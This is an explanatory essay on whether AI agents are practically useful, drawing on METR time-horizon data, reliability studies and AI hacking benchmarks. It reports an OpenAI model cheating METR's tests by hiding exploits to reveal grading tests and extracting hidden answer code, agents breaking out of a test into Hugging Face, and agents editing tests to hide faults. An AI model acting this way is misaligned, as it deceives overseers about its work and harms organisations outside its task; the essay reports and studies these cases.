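# Whether AI agents are useful in practice: the evidence from offensive security and other real work

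## What an AI agent is and what the argument is about

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool and reads the result. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, but software can carry out the actions it requests, such as running programs, opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. At the end of 2024, the large AI companies began announcing agents meant to take over whole pieces of work from people. Critics replied that agents fail too often to be useful. The two sides now have about two years of evidence to argue over, much of it from computer security, where agents have found flaws in software and broken into real organisations.

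### The loop, the scaffold and autonomy

For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair a small program that returns the number of days in a month. Programmers usually write tests for such a program, each of which runs it on one case and compares its answer with the right one. Here, one test fails because the program returns 28 days for February 2024, which had 29.

The model first requests a test run. The surrounding software runs the tests and returns the error message as text. The model then requests the source file, which has a fixed table of month lengths and no rule for leap years. It changes the code so that February has 29 days in years divisible by four, then requests the tests again. The 2024 test now passes, but a test for February 1900 that passed before now fails, because 1900 was not a leap year. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The model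 adds this exception, runs the tests once more, gets no errors and stops.

This is a multi-step task, one in which later actions depend on the results of earlier ones. The first repair was wrong, and the agent found the mistake only because someone had already written a test for 1900. Without that test, the agent would have stopped one round earlier and reported no errors, though the program was still faulty. It could also have made the original error go away by editing the test to expect 28. Much of the argument about agents is about how often such things happen and who notices.

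The software around the model is the scaffold, which many writers call the "harness". It gives the model tools, memory, checks and sometimes sub-agents, which are further runs of a model working on parts of the job. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door, and the scaffold to a person outside who runs the errand on each slip and decides what information goes back in. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code behind its programming agent, Claude Code. Infobae reports that researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around a simple cycle of request and execution. That percentage doesn't show how much of the agent's ability comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. A result obtained with one scaffold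 may not hold for the same model in another.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding. It ranges from a person approving every command to the agent getting a goal and nobody looking until it has finished. An agent's autonomy depends on its owner as well as its ability. For example, Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, describe businesses in November 2026 that were giving agents more capabilities while restricting where they could act alone. So when a company announces that "an AI" did something, it matters which steps a person chose, corrected or approved.

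Researchers often describe the size of job an agent can manage by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only ten minutes for each.

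### What the sceptics said, and when

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of language models, had forecast on 1 January that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. With five months of the year left, Marcus (2025) judged in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that he had been right. The big companies had all released agents, but he knew of none that was reliable outside a narrow use.

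Marcus cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark on which agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks. He also cited a bookkeeping test in which errors piled up over a year of real transactions, though he granted that OpenAI's newest agent had come out too late to be included. He pointed to customers' experiences as well. In March, Fortune (2025) had reported on a survey by the research firm CB Insights of more than 40 buyers of agents, many of whom described "a gap between marketing and reality" and trouble with reliability, integration and security. Marcus explained such failures by arguing that language models imitate the words people use when they do a task but don't understand the task, so a job with many steps gives them many chances to go wrong. He still expected agents to become one of the great time-savers in history, but not on the basis of language models.

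Andrej Karpathy's criticism carried more weight in the industry because he had helped found OpenAI and had run AI at Tesla. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why he spoke of the decade of agents when others spoke of the year of agents. Karpathy answered that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern, but that they don't give agents that kind of work "because they just don't work". He said agents couldn't learn on the job or use a computer properly, and guessed that fixing these problems would take about ten years. He also called Claude and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents, "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily.

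The two statements are consistent given what Karpathy meant by "agent". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time that Karpathy's definition differed from his own, under which Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents just the day before. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "agent" means a model that uses tools in a loop or a replacement for an employee, but Karpathy also had complaints about how the models handled programming. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* reports that he preferred autocomplete at that point because the models struggled with the style and assumptions of a particular project. According to Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, he also argued that public demonstrations and benchmark contests reward narrow tuning and exaggerate the models' ability.

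In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, acknowledged that programming agents had become very good at multi-step problems but argued that the skill had not spread. No equivalent of Claude Code had appeared for other kinds of work, and the general products fell far short. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

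By then Karpathy had already begun to change his mind about using agents for programming. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that in November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions reversed. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He advised anyone whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk", because the errors had moved from syntax to concepts. Agents made a wrong assumption and kept building on it, or wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He thought the main gain was being able to take on projects he would otherwise have skipped, more than finishing sooner. These remarks were about programming, and the February post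 does not withdraw his October complaint that an agent cannot stand in for an employee, which concerned a wider job.

Marcus also shifted his position in the spring of 2026. His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* gave that title to Claude Code and credited its success to the scaffold. The leaked code contained a large block of if-then rules with 486 branch points, which he took as proof that a language model needs conventional rule-based programming around it. Karpathy attributed the same improvement to the models becoming more coherent and persistent. The leaked code doesn't show which explanation is right, because it shows that the rules exist but not how well they would have worked with an older model. The disagreement hardly matters for whether agents are useful, since a buyer gets the model and the scaffold together.

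In the second half of 2026 Marcus complained mostly about danger. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), published on 26 September, cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have done harm, and called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. Early in October he warned of deaths in an interview covered in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). A few days later, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) said that current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and compared them to cars with defective brakes. Marcus had warned about the security of agents since at least August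 2025, but his main complaint that year was that they could not be trusted with tasks like managing a calendar. An agent that breaks into a company against its owner's wishes is seriously unreliable, but the break-in also shows that it can complete a difficult task.

Newport's later criticism is closer to the everyday question. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (August 2026), he described a senior engineer who had written to him in January that Claude Code cut a week's task to two days. The engineer now wrote that features built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss would fire him if it happened again. The code looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to see, and reviewing it properly meant understanding code he had not written, which is slow and easy to skip. He had gone back to programming mostly by hand. Newport added that agents were getting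 expensive as AI companies cut their subsidies on computing, and that the companies' publicity made progress look broader than it was, since nearly every recent breakthrough had come in code or mathematics. He also wrote that none of this makes AI useless.

One engineer's change of mind is weak evidence. Newport says he hears similar things from many others in the industry, but his survey of more than 300 developers, taken the previous winter, found that most had moved to instructing agents. The developers who replied under his post also disagreed. One had to redo most of the work an agent had done on a complicated reinsurance system. Another had built new products with agents all year, some of which earned money. Agents plausibly do better on new code than on old, tangled code, though a comment thread can't establish this.

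*Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post recommending Newport's essay, states the general objection bluntly: a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) gives the same output every time, AI coding tools do not, and no amount of "agentic loops" will change that. The calendar example suggests that this is partly right, because the loop repairs only the errors that a check can detect.

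### Four claims that need separate answers

"Agents don't work" can mean at least four things, and the people quoted above slide between them.

1. Agents cannot finish multi-step tasks.
2. They sometimes can, but too unreliably for anyone to depend on them.
3. Running and checking them costs more than the work is worth.
4. The successes that people report are selected or promotional.

One properly checked success refutes the first claim, at least for tasks of that kind. Testing the second requires knowing how many runs there were, how many failed, and how badly. An agent that finishes a day-long job once in ten tries can do the job, but it is too unreliable to be put in charge of something like payroll. Even the newest models can be very capable and still unreliable. In November 2026 the AI blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described an OpenAI model that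 solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that nobody serious can still deny AI's astounding results, but that unreliability will hold the technology back.

A good success rate doesn't answer the third claim either. Suppose an agent does nine out of ten one-hour jobs correctly, but a person needs seventy minutes to check each one. Doing the work by hand is quicker. Software also has to be maintained after it is written. The programmer James Shore, whom Willison (2026) quoted in May, calculates the maintenance cost as the amount of code times the cost of maintaining each piece. If an agent doubles the amount of code and the cost per piece stays the same, the total doubles. If the code is also twice as hard to maintain, the total quadruples. To keep the total unchanged, the cost per piece has to halve.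 The argument assumes that maintenance grows in proportion to the amount of code for as long as the code exists, which is more realistic for a bank's core systems than for a script someone uses once and deletes.

The fourth claim is about the evidence rather than the agents, so it can be true even if the other three are false. Companies choose which successes to announce and seldom say how many attempts came before. Even a failure can serve as advertising. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary whose title raised the possibility that this was "a very bad marketing stunt" rather than a runaway agent. An independent check can show that a reported success happened, but showing that it was typical also requires knowing about the failures. Sceptics choose their examples too, and one agent getting stuck on a drop-down menu for fourteen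 minutes doesn't show that such failures are typical.

### Why offensive security is a useful test, and how it may flatter agents

Offensive security is the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, with permission (testing) or without it (attack). A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system should forbid, such as read another customer's invoices. It is called a zero-day if the system's makers don't yet know about it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Having an exploit is a stronger result than having spotted the flaw, because many flaws turn out to be impossible to use. Once a vulnerability is publicly known, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number in a public catalogue, even if it isn't serious.

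Professionals do this work under two main arrangements. In a penetration test, a client authorises them to try to break into a system and report its weaknesses. In a bug bounty, a company pays any outsider who reports a valid vulnerability. In both cases, the recipient must triage each report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, new and serious. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use, triage is done by the maintainers who are responsible for the project, many of whom are unpaid.

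Two numbers measure how well a person or an agent finds vulnerabilities. The valid rate is the share of submitted findings that prove to be real; the rest are false positives. Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that were found. If a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and an agent submits 10 findings, of which 8 are real, its valid rate is 80% and its recall is 40%. If the agent had submitted only one finding and it was real, its valid rate would be 100% but its recall only 5%. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires a full list of the program's vulnerabilities, which nobody has outside a prepared test.

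Offensive security has advantages as a test of agents over work such as writing market reports. Success can often be demonstrated because an exploit either opens the system or doesn't, so the agent's own account of its performance counts for little. Agents can also be compared with people, since penetration testers and bounty hunters do the same job for money, sometimes on the same targets. And outsiders often judge the results. Companies paying bounties and software maintainers with many reports to review have no reason to be generous about which findings are valid. This makes selective or promotional claims easier to catch than in most fields, though an agent's developer still decides which results to publicise.

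The field may also suit agents unusually well, because an attacker needs only one way in and can discard failed attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tool that usually fails can therefore still be useful to an attacker, whereas an accounts department could not use it because each failure would be a wrong payment. In practice, attempts are not fully independent (an agent that misreads a system once may misread it the same way fifty times), so the true figure is lower, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. An analysis of agent-run attacks that Willison (2026) quoted in July describes how agents let attackers test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Willison concluded that the best models without guardrails "will find an exploit if there is one to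 be found", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one incident.

A break-in by an AI agent is good evidence that agents can finish multi-step tasks, but rather weak evidence that they are reliable. How much the failed attempts matter depends on who has to deal with them. An attacker whose exploit fails loses some computing time, but when an agent sends a software maintainer a false report, a person has to read it.

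## Why long tasks should defeat agents, and how well that prediction has held

Marcus's point is that a job with many steps gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing a task with n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To finish a 100-step task 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

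The arithmetic is correct for a worker who never notices a mistake and never gets a second attempt, but agents often notice their mistakes and get to try again.

### Repairing errors and trying again

Suppose the agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of its steps now leave a lasting error, so it finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), up from about 37%. Repairing even half of the errors would raise its success rate to 61%. This works only for errors that the agent can notice in time and undo, such as a bug that makes a software test fail. A payment to the wrong account may be noticed too late and be impossible to reverse.

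Repeated attempts help an attacker find one way in, and they can also make up for an agent's low success rate in other work. If an agent completes a task in only 10% of its attempts and its owner runs it 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 88%. The owner then has 20 results, of which perhaps two are right, and needs an easy way to find them.

The check also has to be trustworthy, because failures are nine times as common as successes. If it accepts every correct result but also 5% of the failures, an owner who takes the first result that passes will get a wrong one 31% of the time. If it accepts half of the failures, that rises to 82%.

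The 88% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. In the worst case, an agent with a 10% success rate always solves the same one task in ten and never solves the other nine, so running it 20 times doesn't help. Real agents fall between these two extremes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would solve 94% of the tasks. Because GPT-5 always failed on about a third, retrying can't get it far beyond two thirds.

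### How METR measures a time horizon

METR also produces the best-known measurements of how agents cope with longer tasks. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed; for the rest, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives the agent a 50% and 80% chance of success.

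Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which correspond to a higher p and a higher repair rate in the argument above. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons again:

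| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

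On the enlarged suite, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the values in the table are approximate. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps a similar series of measurements for hacking tasks alone.

A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the agent can replace an employee for two days. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project would often be much quicker. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and no other people involved. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. The horizon also doesn't measure whether agents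 save people time, which METR has examined in a study of programmers.

The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. A few results can therefore change the estimated time horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most. Most of those were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

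Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Several early doublings in the series may have represented little progress.

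### When the agent cheats the check

A check stops being trustworthy when a model can cheat on it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

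METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

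The cheating doesn't show that Sol was incapable of the tasks, and finding a way into a hidden test suite takes some skill. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to run an agent many times and keep whatever passes, because each attempt gives an agent that cheats another chance to find a flaw in the check.

In November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to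 design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can write a quick automatic check for this kind of work, so repeated attempts help much less and companies have more difficulty training models on it.

### Horizons on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from the company's own researchers. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Rates varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are OpenAI's internal estimates of its own product's performance, though they are not very flattering.

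In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about agents' practical ability. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The 16-minute figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

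Part of that gap comes from measuring task length differently, because an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Another part may come from researchers giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam also compares the companies' data with an extrapolation rather than with a METR measurement of the same models. Even so, a tenfold difference in speed can't fully explain a factor of 30 or 40. METR's series is good evidence that agents can finish much longer tasks than they could two years ago, but a manager shouldn't use it to decide which jobs to give them.

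### A half-life for agents

Most buyers need a success rate well above 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate how much shorter a task must be for an agent to do it reliably. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life. If T is that horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T).

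This is the pⁿ argument with minutes in place of steps. Nobody has to decide what counts as a step, because sixty one-minute steps and one sixty-minute step give the same answer. On this model, the chance of failing in each minute fell from about 18% for GPT-4, with its horizon of 3.5 minutes, to about 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, with its horizon of 320 minutes. The compounding argument doesn't rule out such a fall, because it doesn't limit how high p can go.

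Under this model, an agent with a long 50% horizon may still be of little use to someone who needs dependable work. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

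Ord's prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR had measured. The prediction was much too high for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite. That implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

Anyone who had relied on the half-life model would therefore have trusted Opus 4.5 with tasks more than three times too long for 80% reliability. But compared with a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 did badly on short tasks and well on long ones. At a constant failure rate, its measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes, and METR's figure was more than three times that. The measurement was also very uncertain. METR's interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours,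 and the lower end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27. Results from one agent can't settle whether the failure rate is constant.

Results from many models together count against Ord's assumption that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. He withdrew it in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/T)^k), where t is the task's length and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord's original model is the case where k is 1, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which is still above the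 measured 27 minutes. A k of about 0.48 would match the measurement, but Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was close to his estimates for other agents, and Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show a similar pattern. If the failure rate were constant, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimated 35%.

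An agent's failure rate can fall as it works even if it doesn't become more careful. If some tasks contain an obstacle that the agent can never get past, and it usually meets that obstacle early, then the runs that last beyond the first hour will mostly be on tasks it can do, and the failure rate will drop. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which fits this explanation. People's lower k might mean that they recover better from mistakes, but Ord pointed out that it could also come from pooling the results of stronger and weaker people.

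The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is about 4 minutes under the half-life model but about 15 seconds under Hamilton's curve with a k of 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. We therefore can't tell from METR's data how long a task an agent can handle in work such as payroll, where one failure in a hundred is too many.

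### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate also obscures how reliable an agent is over repeated runs of the same task. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries. Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker, who needs only one success, whereas pass^k is relevant to work such as accounting that has to be right every time.

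Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this kind of dependability separately from average success. The researchers, all at Princeton, released the study in February 2026 and later revised it for a machine-learning conference. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, by similar actions and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
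- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm results.

The revised study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent ran every task in two sets five times under the same conditions. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability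 of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Their stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it was no better than before at showing which answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

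Kwa and colleagues attributed longer horizons to greater reliability, meaning that agents make fewer fatal errors on the way to a result and so succeed more often on average. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean getting the same result each time, and deliberately score it separately from average success. Their results therefore don't necessarily contradict Kwa and colleagues' explanation.

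Because of that separation, a model that starts to solve tasks it used to fail can become more useful while its outcome-consistency score falls. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, and one that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04, though most users would prefer the second. Flat scores on this measure therefore don't show that agents have stopped improving. The formula corrects a mistake that readers found in the preprint's version. But outcome consistency is only one of the twelve measures, and the findings that agents are sensitive to wording and poor at telling which answers are wrong don't depend on it.

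Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample and that they tried only one scaffold on each. A scaffold that checked the agent's work and made it try again might have produced steadier results. They also note that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that the language model they used as a judge can be wrong.

They argue that how much consistency an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Programming assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers could reject bad code. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

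## Hacking tests in the laboratory, from single puzzles to a 32-step network attack

Laboratory tests give an agent a hacking task with a known goal, and a program usually checks whether the agent reached it. Testers can repeat the task and count the failures. The tests vary widely in how much help the agent gets and how much it has to do.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent must exploit a deliberate weakness in a small system to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Cybench is a set of 40 such puzzles from hacking competitions.

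Tests of known vulnerabilities use real software. The agent gets an old version of a program, usually with a description of a flaw that its developers have since fixed, and has to trigger the flaw. CVE-Bench has 40 of these tasks and CyberGym has 1,507.

In a simulated network, or cyber range, the agent starts with some access and has to move from machine to machine until it controls a particular target. A puzzle may also take many commands, but on a range the agent has to use what it learned on one machine to get into the next.

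### Puzzles and the cyber time horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. A data analyst with little security knowledge could solve its easiest puzzles, while its expert puzzles are meant for specialists with more than ten years' experience. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert puzzles.

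In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* turned results like these into a time horizon, much as METR does for software tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

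The puzzles are too short to show how much better the models are. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the upper ends of their estimated horizons mean very little. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

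The trend is fairly robust, since the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But it is based on self-contained puzzles, and a model that is very good at them may still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

### Reproducing known flaws

In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent using GPT-4 could exploit 87% of known real-world vulnerabilities when given their published descriptions. This early result has been repeated often, but it came from a test of only 15 vulnerabilities, of which the agent exploited 13. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. A year later, CVE-Bench tested agents on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, and the best agent exploited 13%. The two groups chose different flaws, and with only 15 in the first test, that choice could easily have decided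 the score, so the lower figure doesn't mean agents had got worse.

*CyberGym* (2025) was meant to be too large for that to happen, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent gets the program's code and a text description of the flaw, and has to write an input that reproduces it. At first the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic later reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Microsoft announced 88.45% for a system of many cooperating agents, and its *Beyond the benchmark* gives 96.5% for a rebuilt version.

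The last figure uses a looser standard than the task the test's designers described, which was to reproduce a particular vulnerability. Microsoft counts any crash the system causes, even if it comes from a different flaw. This is a reasonable way to score a bug-finding tool, since the other flaw may be just as real.

Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 tasks that its system had failed. The best combination solved 23 of them, and from this the company projected an overall score of 98.1%. The projection assumes that the newer models would also solve all 1,455 tasks that the old version had passed, which Microsoft did not rerun. Agents often fail at tasks they have solved before, so a full rerun could well produce a lower score.

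In 8 of the 52 failures, the system didn't find the flaw. In 10 it found the flaw but dismissed it as a false positive, and in 34 it couldn't produce a working input. Proving a vulnerability was harder than noticing it, at least when the system had been told there was one.

### Finding the flaw, and turning it into an attack

Two newer tests require agents to do more than reproduce a vulnerability. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), by Shi, Rheem and colleagues, the agent no longer gets a description of the vulnerability. It has to find one in a project, write an input that triggers it and repair the code without breaking the project's existing tests. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, and each attempt is limited to 90 minutes and $10.

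The best agent, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did all three things in 65.9% of 920 tasks. Its repair also fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind in only 22.2% of the tasks. In its other successes, it repaired different flaws in the same old code. When the researchers supplied the crashing input and asked only for a repair, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.1% of the time, so finding and triggering flaws was much harder for it than repairing them. Some repairs in the study only stopped the crash where it appeared and left the underlying defect in place.

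These scores depend heavily on the budget and the scaffold. Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% of the tasks under the $10 limit and 62.6% without it. In an earlier round on 615 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.6% with Anthropic's scaffold and 5.4% with an open-source one that filled the model's memory by reading whole files.

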